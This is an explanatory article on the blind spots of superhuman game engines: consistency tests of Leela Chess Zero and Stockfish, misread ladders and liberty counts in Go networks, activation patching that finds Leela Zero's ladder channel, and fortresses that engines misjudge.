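The four rates are not quite comparable. For rotation and reflection, the researchers recorded the largest difference among all versions of a board, so the engine had several chances to fail on each board, while colour mirroring involves only one comparison.

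The two checks that play a move can also produce a gap through averaging alone. The paper defines a position's evaluation as the value of its best move, which is an average over the visits that went through that move. Suppose a player has one legal move, and the search then spends 300 visits on the opponent's best reply, averaging 0.6 for the opponent, and 100 on worse replies, averaging −0.2. The forced move's value is the average over all 400 visits, which is 0.4 for the opponent. After the move is played, the evaluation is the value of the best reply alone, 0.6. The gap is 0.2, although the search covered the same positions both times. Small gaps in these checks are therefore weak evidence of a misjudged position. Colour mirroring and rotation avoid the problem because the evaluation is averaged the same way for both boards.

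### The rook move to e8

The clearest failure comes from a master game with Black to move. Leela recommends Re8 (rook to e8) and gives Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After the move, its estimate drops to 0 per cent, because Re8 allows White to checkmate.

Leela would have played Re8, which loses a position it had evaluated as winning. The second search had only 400 visits, so White's answer was not especially deep. The search before the move had to divide its visits among all of Black's options and their consequences, and it evidently gave White's strongest reply too little weight. The error therefore seems to lie in how the search allocated its visits.

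Recommended moves produced a gap above 0.5 in 0.03 per cent of positions, about one in 3,300. An engine that made 30 middlegame moves per game would encounter such a gap about once in 110 games. This is only a rough upper guide to how often Leela blunders at this budget, because some of the moves may have turned out better than the engine thought. The positions also come from games between people, and Leela might have avoided many of them in its own games.

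### Why orientation matters more than colour

Leela passes the colour-mirroring test mostly because of how its software presents a position to the network. The input is 112 planes, each an 8 by 8 grid of numbers, according to Leela Chess Zero's documentation. For the current position, six planes mark the pieces of the player to move and six mark the opponent's. The software also turns the board to face the player to move, a convention that Monroe and colleagues describe for their newer network too. A white king on e1 with White to move therefore produces the same piece planes as a black king on e8 with Black to move, so the network has little opportunity to treat the two differently.

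A few mirrored positions still get different evaluations. ChessLC0's *encoding_simple.py*, which reproduces one version of Leela's input format, includes a separate plane of ones when Black is to move and zeros otherwise. If the tested network receives such a plane, its inputs for a position and its mirror image differ. A slight difference in the network's output could then become a large one when the evaluation depends on whether the search tries a particular move in time. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

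Leela does not convert rotated boards to the same input. The network's number suggests it comes from Leela's T80 training run, which began in April 2022 with a convolutional network, according to the Leela Chess Zero wiki. A convolutional network slides small filters, here 3 by 3 squares, across the board. Each filter stays the same as it moves, but the weights within it can differ, so a pattern and its rotation can produce different results. Near the end of the value calculation, another layer has separate weights for every square. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that a rook in one corner counts the same as a rook in the opposite corner.

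The network has to learn that equivalence from its games, which provide little evidence of it. Nearly all of them have pawns on the board for most of their length, and up and down are different when there are pawns. Silver and colleagues gave chess's lack of symmetry as the reason AlphaZero did not add rotated and reflected positions to its training data, as AlphaGo Zero had done for Go.

A left-right reflection, by contrast, still gives an equivalent position when there are pawns, as long as neither side can castle. Some developers build this symmetry in. In *Devlog of Leorik*, the developer lithander explains that the network in the chess engine Leorik could not encode the symmetry, so it needed explicit mirroring.

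The test boards were also unusual because they had no pawns, the pieces stood on random squares, and no earlier moves led to them. The results therefore can't separate the effect of orientation from the effect of unfamiliar positions. Fluri and colleagues could have separated the two by reflecting ordinary middlegames left to right, using positions where neither player still had the right to castle, but they did not include that test.

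### What more search does

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with search budgets from one visit to 3,200. The first hundred visits made the largest difference. The share of positions with gaps above 0.5 fell from 3.2 per cent (about 12,800 positions) without search to 0.07 per cent (280) at 100 visits.

Progress then slowed. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits, eight times the search, cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Gaps above 0.05 went from 19.5 to 6.5 per cent, and gaps above 0.25 from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the decline is close to a straight line. In these terms, the number of failures is roughly proportional to

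visits^(−k),

with k between about 0.5 and 0.9. Doubling the search removes between 30 and 47 per cent of the failures.

Those factors describe the smaller gaps. The largest disappeared faster, and at 1,600 visits no gap in the sample exceeded 0.75. The gap at Re8 would be well above 1 if Leela recognised the mate after the move, so errors that large had disappeared with four times the search.

More search appears to reduce rotation failures less than recommended-move failures. At 400 visits, 6.1 per cent of the random boards had a gap above 0.1 and 0.09 per cent had one above 0.5. At 1,600 visits, the figures were 3.8 and 0.05 per cent in a random sample of 50,000 boards. The same fourfold increase in search cut recommended-move gaps above 0.1 from 2.6 to 1.0 per cent. Rotation failures may persist partly because every position the search reaches from a pawnless board is also pawnless, so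 the same bias can affect the whole subtree.

### Breeding worse boards

Random sampling mostly produces boards that Leela evaluates consistently, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through selection, recombination and small random changes. They scored each board by the difference between Leela's evaluation of it and its evaluation of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. Boards with higher scores were more likely to be used to produce the next generation.

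Each population had 1,000 random boards. The algorithm paired boards with high scores and exchanged some of their pieces, for example trading one board's two knights for the other's two bishops. Then it altered each board slightly, by moving a piece, changing the player to move, or replacing a piece with another type for both sides. After at most 20 generations it started again with new boards, until it had examined 50,000 in all. The method requires access only to the engine's evaluations, not to the network's parameters.

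With 1,600 visits, random sampling found evaluation gaps above 0.75 in 0.01 per cent of boards, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09 per cent. The paper's "up to 9×" comes from this comparison, which amounts to about five boards against 45. Two further runs of the genetic algorithm gave 0.2 and 0.08 per cent. The second run also found at least one gap above 1, which random sampling never did at this budget. The researchers' post gives a factor of 40, from 0.01 to 0.4 per cent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Five boards are also too few for a reliable ratio, and boards in one population can be closely related.

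The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling did, with 8.9 per cent of its boards showing a gap above 0.05, compared with 15 per cent of random boards. It concentrated on the kind of failure it was set to find. So a low failure rate on random boards doesn't guarantee that severe failures are hard to find, even for someone who can only query the engine.

### Stockfish fails for other reasons

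Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one using its neural network and the other its older hand-written evaluation. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each version's search until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela with 400 visits. The neural version had to search about 81,000 positions per move and the older one about 4.1 million.

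Both versions failed all four checks. The version with the neural network had gaps above 0.5 in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of positions, depending on the check. The version with the older evaluation, which used a much larger search, had them in 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. When the researchers cut the older version's search to 81,000 positions, its failure rates rose to between 1.0 and 6.9 per cent. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

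Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, while Leela uses 1 and −1 only for forced checkmates. This makes the gaps between Stockfish's evaluations larger, so these rates do not show that it is less consistent than Leela. Comparing the checks within each engine is more informative. Leela was by far most consistent under colour mirroring, with gaps above 0.1 in 0.07 per cent of positions. Neural Stockfish had gaps that large in 15.3 per cent of positions under mirroring, nearly as often as in the check on recommended moves. Mirrored positions are evidently not easy for every engine, which supports the explanation that Leela's consistency on them comes from its input.

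Méndez and colleagues had tested Stockfish 15 in a similar way in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023). Besides rules about symmetries and recommended moves, they checked whether replacing a side's piece with a stronger one ever lowered that side's evaluation. In tests on more than 40,000 positions, they found deviations from every rule. But they let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random boards, endgames or checkmate problems.

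Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced those results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and then changed the conditions. Doubling the search depth to 20 half-moves did not help on the original positions, where colour-mirroring failures increased. It helped a great deal on positions from real games. In 21,000 positions from games played on Lichess, left-right reflection produced almost no differences above 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) at depth 20. They also let Stockfish analyse 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the failures stopped beyond some depth.

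Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences between Stockfish's evaluations of equivalent positions to the order in which it examines moves. Stockfish lists the legal moves in a different order on a reflected board, and its alpha-beta search decides which lines to skip based on what it has already examined. When the researchers made the orders correspond, more than 95 per cent of the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on real positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, only about 10 per cent of the differences on random positions and 5 per cent of those on real positions disappeared completely, though around half became negligible.

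Martin and colleagues call this a feature and not a bug, because enforcing a consistent order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That view is reasonable for its developers, but in 0.4 per cent of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the equivalent board, so one of the evaluations was wrong. The explanation doesn't directly apply to Leela, which uses a different search and a network with no built-in rotational symmetry.

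Language models are far less consistent than either engine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. No model gave both versions evaluations within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6 per cent of the pairs.

### Rare failures on artificial boards

A chess player who commented on the LessWrong post raised two objections to the Leela experiments. First, Leela might not be superhuman at 400 or even 1,600 visits. On the commenter's computer, a similar version of Leela found the winning rook move in both positions of one mirrored pair after about 12,000 visits, which took a few seconds. Second, Leela learns from games, so boards with no pawns and randomly placed pieces may be unlike anything it meets in play.

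One of the researchers replied that an outside test had put a 2021 version of Leela at a human rating of roughly 3000 with 100 visits and 3300 with 1,000. The world's best human players are rated below 3000. The commenter then accepted that the engine was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of visits. Only the rotation and reflection checks used artificial positions. The other three checks, including the one that exposed Re8, used positions from master games.

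The reply settles the question of playing strength but does not refute the observation about 12,000 visits. This search budget is 30 times the one in the main experiments, but it is ordinary for someone analysing a game at home. The researcher also acknowledged that a pair of positions that exposes the problem in one version of Leela may not expose it in another.

Fluri and colleagues accept that the failures are rare but argue that severe mistakes still matter when people rely on individual decisions. About 99.9 per cent of the pawnless boards had no gap above 0.5, so Leela does not systematically misjudge pawnless boards. A consistency check finds wrong evaluations but does not identify what they have in common. The researchers suggest using the positions it finds to guide the training of an opponent that could steer a chess engine into its mistakes, but they did not attempt this.

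## Ladders and liberty counting in Go networks

Some failures in Go follow a simple pattern, unlike those errors in chess. Engines trained by self-play kept misreading ladders, which are often the first tactic a beginner learns, according to Wang and colleagues.

### A ladder, move by move

A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Suppose White has a stone at E5 and Black has stones at D5, E4 and F4. Black plays E6, which leaves the white stone one liberty, at F5. White extends to F5 and has two liberties again, at G5 and F6. Black plays G5, White extends to F6, Black plays F7 and White extends to G6. The stones now have the same shape as before, one point further up and to the right.

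White never gets more than two liberties, and Black takes one away each turn. With nothing in the way, the chase runs into the top right corner, where White runs out of room and loses 28 stones. The sequence is 55 moves long but easy to predict, because each side has only one move that keeps the chase going.

Suppose White also has a stone at Q16, a common opening point eleven columns and eleven rows from E5. When the fleeing stones reach it, the group has three liberties and Black can't put it back in atari. White escapes, and Black's stones are scattered along both sides of the path, where White can often threaten two of them at once. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker. A stone at Q10 would be too far from the path to matter.

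Misreading a ladder does serious damage to either side. Black may start one that fails, or White may run from one that works and lose more stones with every move.

When MikeKyle, in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, asked other players how ladders affect learning by self-play, one replied that humans seldom read a ladder to the end. Instead, he said, they apply a "rule of six", under which only stones on six neighbouring diagonals along the path can matter. A 4 dan player answered that he didn't use the rule and wasn't sure what it was. Both the rule and reading the ladder to the end work. Reading it out is slower, but a beginner can do it by pointing at the board and following the zigzag.

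### What makes it hard for an engine

A convolutional network combines each point with its immediate neighbours, so information moves one point per layer. A block in Leela Zero's network has two such layers, so it takes five or six blocks before a stone at Q16 can affect what the network computes at E5. Large networks have 20 or 40 blocks, which is enough to cover the distance. But they also have to learn that a stone at Q16 decides what happens at E5 while one at Q10 does not, even though only empty points lie between Q16 and E5, and to do so for every starting point and all four diagonal directions. KataGo's developer considers this learning the hard part.

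Search can make up for a network that can't judge ladders, but ladders are hard for Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation adds one new position, so reading the 55-move chase takes at least 55 simulations that all stay on the correct path. Facebook AI (2019), announcing new results on ELF OpenGo, pointed out that a search can favour each correct move and still be unlikely to pick all of them. If it chose the right continuation 95 per cent of the time, it would get through 55 moves in a row about 6 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the choices are independent, but once a few simulations reach the end of the chase, their results change the averages that guide later simulations.

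With enough visits, the search solves the ladder, but KataGo's developer explains that it has to solve it again in every other variation where it appears. Even an exchange of moves in a distant corner creates a new branch, where the search can't reuse the earlier result. A person reads the ladder once and rereads it only when a new stone might have changed the result. An engine can therefore handle a ladder on the board correctly but misjudge ladders that would arise several moves later.

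### The ELF OpenGo experiment

Tian and colleagues tested how ladder play develops during training. They had entered their prototype on CGOS, an online server where Go programs play each other, and collected 100 games with ladders from the server. From each game they took the position where the ladder was decided, then rotated and reflected it to get eight versions, or 800 positions in all. They measured how often networks from successive stages of ELF OpenGo's main training run made a mistake in these positions.

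Ladder play generally improved as long as the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the network, stayed the same. The researchers divided the learning rate by ten twice, after 500,000 and 1,000,000 batches. After a cut, ladder play got worse before it recovered. The paper does not explain why. The network became a much stronger player over the whole run, so skill at ladders does not always improve along with general strength.

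The final stages still produced mistakes with 1,600 visits per move. Increasing this to 6,400 visits generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Even 80,000 visits per move may not have been enough for the prototype, which used about that many in its 20 wins against professionals. The prototype's estimate of its chances sometimes fell suddenly in those games, and Tian and colleagues give ladders as an example of the weaknesses responsible. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but couldn't hold it.

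The 100 scenarios test difficult ladders, so the mistake rate on them is not the rate in ordinary games. The eight versions of each position are also not independent examples. The experiment is better evidence about the trend than about how often ELF OpenGo lost a game to a ladder.

In the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a user compared two released versions on a single ladder from a professional game. The first version favoured trying to escape a working ladder, which only loses more stones. The second briefly favoured the same move but rejected it after a few thousand visits. The user noted that a search of 1,600 visits might end while the second version still favoured the move.

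Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to learning the general ladder pattern and memorise particular situations instead. Facebook AI adds that the network probably needs extra training for each extra length of ladder. A direct test would train a network on ladders of some lengths and test it on others, but neither source reports doing this.

### Two players with the same blindness

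Leela Zero's users reported similar trouble a year earlier. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, a January 2018 thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Uberdude linked to a game in which the engine misplayed ladders against a human. Leela Zero was then only about as strong as a 1 dan amateur, so the game is not an example of a superhuman engine failing at a beginner's tactic.

In another game discussed in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), Leela Zero played what looked like a ladder breaker, but the stone didn't break the ladder, which was only about eight points long. Uberdude suggested that the network had learned what breakers look like, stones in the ladder's diagonal path, without working out whether they worked. Another player attributed the mistake to the small network's limited range, which just covered the ladder itself but probably not the consequences of the added stone.

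Bill Spight, a regular on the forum, proposed that self-play perpetuated the problem. If neither copy of the network can predict whether a ladder works, neither plays it out, so the training games never include the result. He conceded that the network might eventually learn, but very slowly.

Others doubted that ladders would stay unplayed. A player called moha argued that the losing side has good reason to gamble on a ladder it can't read, so some ladders should be played to the end. MikeKyle made a similar point and wondered why engines didn't seek out ladders when losing and avoid them when winning. kwhyte replied that random variation in self-play would start many ladders but rarely finish a long one, and that stopping a third of the way across the board is disastrous for the side that stops. From such games, a network could learn never to start a ladder or never to abandon one, without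 learning which ladders work.

According to moha, Leela Zero's networks alternated for a time between favoring and avoiding ladders, probably depending on whether their training games contained more wins or losses from them. The test matches may have contributed to this alternation. The project abandoned a match between two networks when the early results were one-sided enough, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones, and ladders produce quick wins. These are impressions from people who followed the project closely, and they are not based on measurements.

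Results from other engines show that shared blindness is not permanent. ELF OpenGo's ladder play improved with training, and DeepMind observed that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, though late. The policy learns from the search's choices, so when the search reads a ladder to its end and rejects it, the network gets an example of a bad ladder even though nobody plays it.

Spight's argument still helps explain why learning is slow. Competent players don't play ladders out either, because the side that would lose the chase doesn't start it. As the engine improves, complete ladders become rarer in its training games, and the value output has fewer finished examples to learn from.

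### Inside Leela Zero's network

Researchers have also examined Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 blocks, to find which parts evaluate ladders. They chose Leela Zero because nobody had given it any information about ladders, so any ability to evaluate them came from training. They studied only the policy output, without search.

One experiment used 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, Black is chasing a white group and has to decide whether to continue, and the boards differ only in that one has a ladder breaker. The network gave the continuing move a geometric mean probability of 39.7 per cent when the ladder worked and 3.4 per cent when the breaker was there. So the network can tell the two cases apart, at least for simple ladders.

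The method for locating this ability is called activation patching. The network's internal state after each block consists of 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. The researchers ran the network on the board without the breaker, but replaced some of these numbers with the ones it had computed for the board with the breaker. If L is the logarithm of the probability of continuing the ladder, the effect of a replacement is

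effect = (L patched − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker).

An effect of 0 means the replaced numbers had no influence on the decision. An effect of 100 per cent means they account for all the difference, and the network treats a working ladder as a broken one.

Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the next most influential channel. The replacement changed only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, and it lowered the probability of continuing a working ladder from about 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. The network also distinguishes working ladders from broken ones almost as early as it can. In one example, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the point where Black would play, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards by then.

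Changing the channel changed the move probabilities, which is good evidence that the channel causes the decision. It does not explain how the network reads ladders. When the researchers moved one of the black stones so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel apparently registers a stone in the diagonal path. Some other part of the network must recognise that a ladder exists, and the researchers did not find that part.

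How the network computes channel 118 is also mostly unknown. The researchers identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, but together these reproduced only about 40 per cent of its effect. They concentrated on ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Further work found a similar early channel for each of the other three directions, which the network had to learn separately even though the rules of Go are the same in every direction.

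The 50 pairs used only two starting lengths, because the network's judgement was much worse when the chase had already gone on for a shorter or longer distance. The researchers thought long ladders were too rare in training for the network to learn them. This fits Facebook AI's claim that each length needs its own examples, although the evidence comes from a different engine. An indicator that responds to a stone in the path would also explain why Leela Zero once played a ladder breaker that failed to break the ladder, but that network was much smaller, and nobody has looked in it for a counterpart to channel 118.

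### Convolution or self-play?

Tian and colleagues blamed the type of network for bad ladder play, and Spight blamed the training games. An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, helps to separate the two explanations. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human amateurs. One was entirely convolutional. The other had three transformer blocks, in which information can pass directly between any two points on the board.

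The researchers then froze both networks and trained a small added output on each to predict whether a group would escape from a ladder. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from the human games for this, with equal numbers of escapes and captures. The added output could predict little unless the frozen network had already extracted the relevant information.

On 166,500 separate test ladders, the convolutional network was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the network with transformer blocks. The output ranged from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and the researchers counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. Some of the convolutional network's 41 per cent counted as wrong were therefore uncertain outputs, so its score may not be as close to guessing as it looks.

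Since neither network learned from self-play, a blindness shared by two copies of a network can't explain the difference. The result supports Tian and colleagues' suspicion about convolution. It doesn't rule out a shortage of examples as a further cause, because strong human players seldom play ladders out either, and the better network still failed on one ladder in five. Both networks were small, and the test used no search. The transformer blocks also made the network less vulnerable to the cyclic-group attack.

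### Counting the liberties of large groups

Go networks also misjudge how many liberties a large group has, though a person can count them easily with some care. Three stones at C3, C4 and D4 form one group. C3 touches three empty points, C4 touches two and D4 touches three, which makes eight. But C3 and D4 both touch D3, so the group has only seven liberties. To count correctly, one has to follow the whole group and include each empty point only once. On a 19 by 19 board, a group can wind from one side to the other and have many such shared points.

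KataGo's developer reports that networks count liberties well on small groups but have trouble with large ones, especially those with arms sticking out in many directions. Leela Zero's users collected positions in which its network failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a certain move would put it there. The developer thinks these cases suggest that the network has many rules of thumb instead of a general counting procedure, and that these rules nearly always work but training never corrects the rare combinations where they don't.

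A strong player, human or not, might never learn to count liberties literally, because what matters in a fight is how many moves the opponent needs to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties, but the opponent must spend a move connecting some stones before filling one of them. The capture takes three moves, so the group effectively has three liberties. This effective count can change depending on which enemy group is in the fight, and it isn't always a whole number. A network that learned it would be better at Go than one that counted empty points, but the effective count is harder to get exactly right.

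The forum post *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* describes a two-stone handicap game between Leela Zero and Tencent's PhoenixGo. Leela Zero estimated its winning chances at up to 90 per cent but overlooked a shortage of liberties that came from filling in its own. White had to stop Black from using a stone that looked dead, and Leela Zero missed this even when the user raised the search to 10,000 visits. This is a single position, and the failure may be more a missed tactic than a counting error.

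### Giving the network the facts

A conventional program can count liberties and read simple ladders without error, so a developer can run one first and give the network the results as part of its input. The original AlphaGo had two inputs for ladders. According to a participant in MikeKyle's thread, DeepMind removed them from AlphaGo Zero to show that an engine could play at the top level without hand-made features. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo left them out too, partly to check that DeepMind's result could be repeated. The engines with the best-documented ladder problems were therefore ones whose designers had chosen not to include ladder inputs.

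Wu did the opposite with KataGo, giving its network information about both liberties and ladders. One input marks moves that would catch an opponent's stones in a ladder.

The developer's own tests suggest that the two kinds of input fix different problems. As far as he could tell, adding liberty counts eliminated the blind spots for shortages of liberties, although the engine could still misjudge whether a group would live. The counts didn't significantly improve ladder play, because the groups in an unplayed ladder are small and the network can already count their liberties. With the ladder information added, the engine never got a common ladder wrong, again as far as he could tell. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with him, describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo. These are the developer's informal assessments, and running a test like Tian and colleagues' with and without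 the inputs would give stronger evidence.

KataGo also has a more general way to carry information across the board. At several places in the network, global pooling computes the mean and maximum of some channels over the whole board and makes them available at every point. Wu found that this greatly improved the later stages of training. Global pooling seems less useful for ladders, since a mean or maximum can show that a stone exists somewhere on the board but not which diagonal it is on.

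The ladder input makes an engine more likely to miss the occasional cases where it is right to chase a group that will escape. In these cases, the forcing moves place stones across the board that help to kill a different group there, as in a famous game by Lee Sedol. When the input marks a ladder as broken, the engine spends less of its search on the chase. KataGo's developer accepted this drawback because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

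Some players in MikeKyle's thread also worried about speed, since the program has to check for ladders throughout the search and not just once per move. They didn't settle whether an engine with the check would win more games given the same thinking time. Someone suggested giving the network only the nearest stones along each diagonal and letting it work out the rest. According to moha, a few people had tried this successfully.

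KataGo has remained vulnerable to the cyclic-group exploit despite having information about liberties. Its developer attributes the weakness to a faulty local rule for judging whether a group is alive.

### The ladder KataGo misread in 2021

*KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), a forum post from December 2021, shows KataGo misreading a ladder despite its special inputs. Playing Black against Leela Zero, KataGo chose a move that relied on a ladder a few moves later, but the ladder didn't work. The highest-rated 40-block network of the time still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 visits.

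The user had first seen the mistake about six months earlier and waited to see whether training would correct it, but it didn't. An older KataGo network, the last from before volunteers began supplying computing power for training, handled the position correctly. The user asked whether further training could create new blind spots. One position isn't enough to answer that, but it shows that a later network can fail where an earlier one succeeded, as happened with ELF OpenGo after its learning rate fell.

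KataGo's developer replied that the engine was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". That seems right. A program that follows the basic chase will not necessarily find a clever way to interrupt it, so the network and search may have had to find the interruption themselves. The position is also harder than the ladders beginners learn. Another player on the forum could not find the ladder in the posted diagram, where it appears only after several more moves. The developer said he would see whether the position could serve as a training example.

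It is unclear how often KataGo's 2026 networks misread ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers (2025)* still uses ladders as an example of what superhuman engines get wrong, but its evidence is the ELF OpenGo result from 2019. Ju and colleagues' networks are newer, but they are small and were tested on ladders without search. The 2021 position is more relevant because it comes from KataGo. Sunshower attached the moves, so anyone with a current network could check whether it still plays into that ladder.

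## Fortresses and locked positions in chess

A ladder in Go ends after a few dozen moves, so a search that follows it far enough gets the right answer. A fortress in chess has no such ending, because the side with more material can keep moving its pieces through positions that all look equally promising without getting any closer to winning.

### What these positions look like

Suppose White has pawns on e4, f5 and g6 and Black has pawns on e5, f6 and g7, so that each pawn blocks the one in front of it. Black's king is on f8, and White has a king and an extra bishop. An extra bishop usually wins when there are pawns left, but this one moves only on light squares, so it can't attack the black pawns, which all stand on dark squares. The white king can't take the pawns on e5 and f6 because other pawns protect them. Black moves the king back and forth between f8 and e7, and White can't make progress.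 Zahavy and colleagues tested engines on this fortress and on versions in which White has four or nine bishops. The extra bishops also move on light squares, so the result is still a draw.

In a locked position, the pawns and sometimes the pieces block each other so that neither side can break through. A well-known example comes from the physicist Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's king, queen and rooks are packed together on the left edge of the board, and neither they nor Black's pawns can move. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they are all on dark squares. White's pawns are on light squares, so if the white king stays on light squares too, the bishops have nothing to attack. White can draw by moving the king this way, but anything else loses. For example, taking one of the trapped rooks with a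 pawn lets Black's pieces out.

Many positions are both fortresses and locked positions, and the terms are loosely defined. In *Formal definition of fortresses*, a post on a chess-programming forum, grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson asked whether anyone had defined fortresses formally. He started from an informal description that includes firmly blocked pawns and a stronger side whose king can't get in. These features depend on the whole board, and one open square can change the result.

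### Why search seldom finds the draw

These positions are draws because the stronger side has no plan that works. In the bishop example, a person can see this by noticing that the bishop will never attack a pawn. A tree search only tries sequences of moves, and none of them ends in a draw until a rule stops the game.

Repetition seldom ends play in a fortress, because the stronger side can avoid repeating positions. White's bishop can stand on up to 29 squares, and the white king can reach even more. The 50-move rule can still end it, but only after 100 half-moves. An engine that looked at just three moves in each position would have more than half a million positions to examine after 12 half-moves.

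An AlphaZero-style engine searches unevenly, so it can follow a promising line much deeper than an even search would. But in a fortress no line is better than the others, so the search is unlikely to concentrate on one. The engine then depends on the network's values for the positions it reaches, and averaging those values doesn't correct the error if the network overrates an extra bishop in all of them.

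Valuing material highly is right in most games, so training does little to discourage it. Zahavy and colleagues also think AZ probably saw nothing like their test positions in self-play, since chess players had collected and composed them to trick computers. The network can learn from the move counter in its input that a high count makes a draw more likely. But a high count shows only that there has been no progress for a while, whereas in a fortress progress is impossible even when the count is zero.

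The researchers' comments on individual positions suggest how much material affects Stockfish's evaluations, although they used a web version that was not at full strength. Stockfish evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop. It got the position wrong when Black had two, although the second bishop can't do anything the first one can't. In another variation, Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for Black even though White could force checkmate in five moves. An engine therefore can't solve the problem by treating every locked position as a draw.

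### When a wrong evaluation becomes a wrong move

An engine playing White in the bishop example might evaluate the position as winning, but this does no harm because no reasonable move changes the result. The error matters earlier, when the engine decides whether to enter the fortress.

In a 1970 game described in McShane's *Man and machine* (2025), Laszlo Hazai was losing to Arshak Petrosian and moved his queen to a square where a knight could take it. Petrosian took the queen, and Hazai recaptured with a pawn that helped to lock the position. When Petrosian tried to bring his queen in on the other side of the board, Hazai gave up a pawn to close that side too, and the players agreed a draw. Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture. According to Zahavy and colleagues, many chess engines fall for the same trap.

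An engine that doesn't recognise a locked position may also take risks trying to win. The same researchers describe how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the engine overreached. Rybka was not an AlphaZero-style engine, and such wins have become rare as engines have improved.

An engine can also make the opposite error. It can evaluate a position as lost but still choose the only move that saves the game, because every other move looks even worse. A test that checks moves would count this as a success, so the error would show up only in a test that checks evaluations.

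### Steingrimsson's tests of Leela

Steingrimsson published the main study of fortresses in Leela Chess Zero in 2021. He collected fortress positions, altered them by adding or removing pieces, and tested several of Leela's networks on them. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary, even the best network did not solve all the positions with a million visits per move, 2,500 times the budget at which Fluri and colleagues found most of their inconsistencies.

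In many positions, Leela missed the right move because its search had not explored that move enough. It did better when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of only the first and guided it through the stages of the solution. In other positions, Leela chose the right move but misjudged the position. More exploration helps mainly when the right move has not been tried.

Steingrimsson concluded that Leela had trouble generalising to these positions and suggested training a varied group of engines. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, which he co-wrote with Czech, Blüml and colleagues, reports that the kind of output a network produces can matter more than its size. Networks that predicted separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as well as the number of moves left in the game, did better on fortresses and outperformed much larger networks.

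A plausible reason is that an evaluation of 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, can mean either a certain draw or a wild position in which either side may win. Separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss distinguish the two. A prediction of the number of moves left adds information, because games in which neither side can make progress tend to last a long time. Czech and colleagues added both outputs to their engine and gained 33 Elo points, but that measures general strength, not skill at fortresses.

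### The queen sacrifice of April 2025

Leela sometimes handles fortresses well. On 8 April 2025 it played Black against Stockfish in an online computer tournament and came under attack on the kingside. On move 47 Stockfish moved a knight to f5, with an evaluation that McShane describes as essentially a certain win. Leela took the knight with its queen and let a pawn recapture.

That left White with a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight, but the pawns blocked White's pieces from getting through. Stockfish, as White, maneuvered for more than 30 moves, then gave up a rook for a pawn to open the position. Black's remaining pieces still covered every square where the queen could enter, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. McShane notes that humans can readily see the fortress that Stockfish missed. Stockfish won the match overall.

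Uski posted the game on a chess-programming forum in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, and members ran other engines on the position after the knight move. An older version of Leela found the sacrifice at once. It put White ahead by 0.85 after the sacrifice and by 8.27 after the next-best move, on a scale where 1 is roughly a pawn. Leela did not evaluate the position as a draw, but to choose the sacrifice it only had to rate giving up the queen as much better than the alternatives.

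Stockfish 17.1 could also find the sacrifice. After one member stepped it through the game and back and let it search for about five minutes, it ranked the sacrifice first, with White ahead by 3.12, compared with 5.27 after the next-best move. The engines therefore differed mainly in how they evaluated the resulting position, which explains why Stockfish allowed the sacrifice. A related engine, searching from White's side, recommended the same knight move at +4.24 after 775 million positions. None of the main lines it printed included Black's queen sacrifice.

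Stockfish's evaluation fell slowly. Stockfish still put White ahead by 1.03 when given the position after 80 moves of the game. When the member took it back to the position before the sacrifice, its evaluation returned to 1.99 after a search of almost nine billion positions. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, did much better. It settled on the sacrifice within seconds and brought its evaluation down to 0.11 in about 27 minutes.

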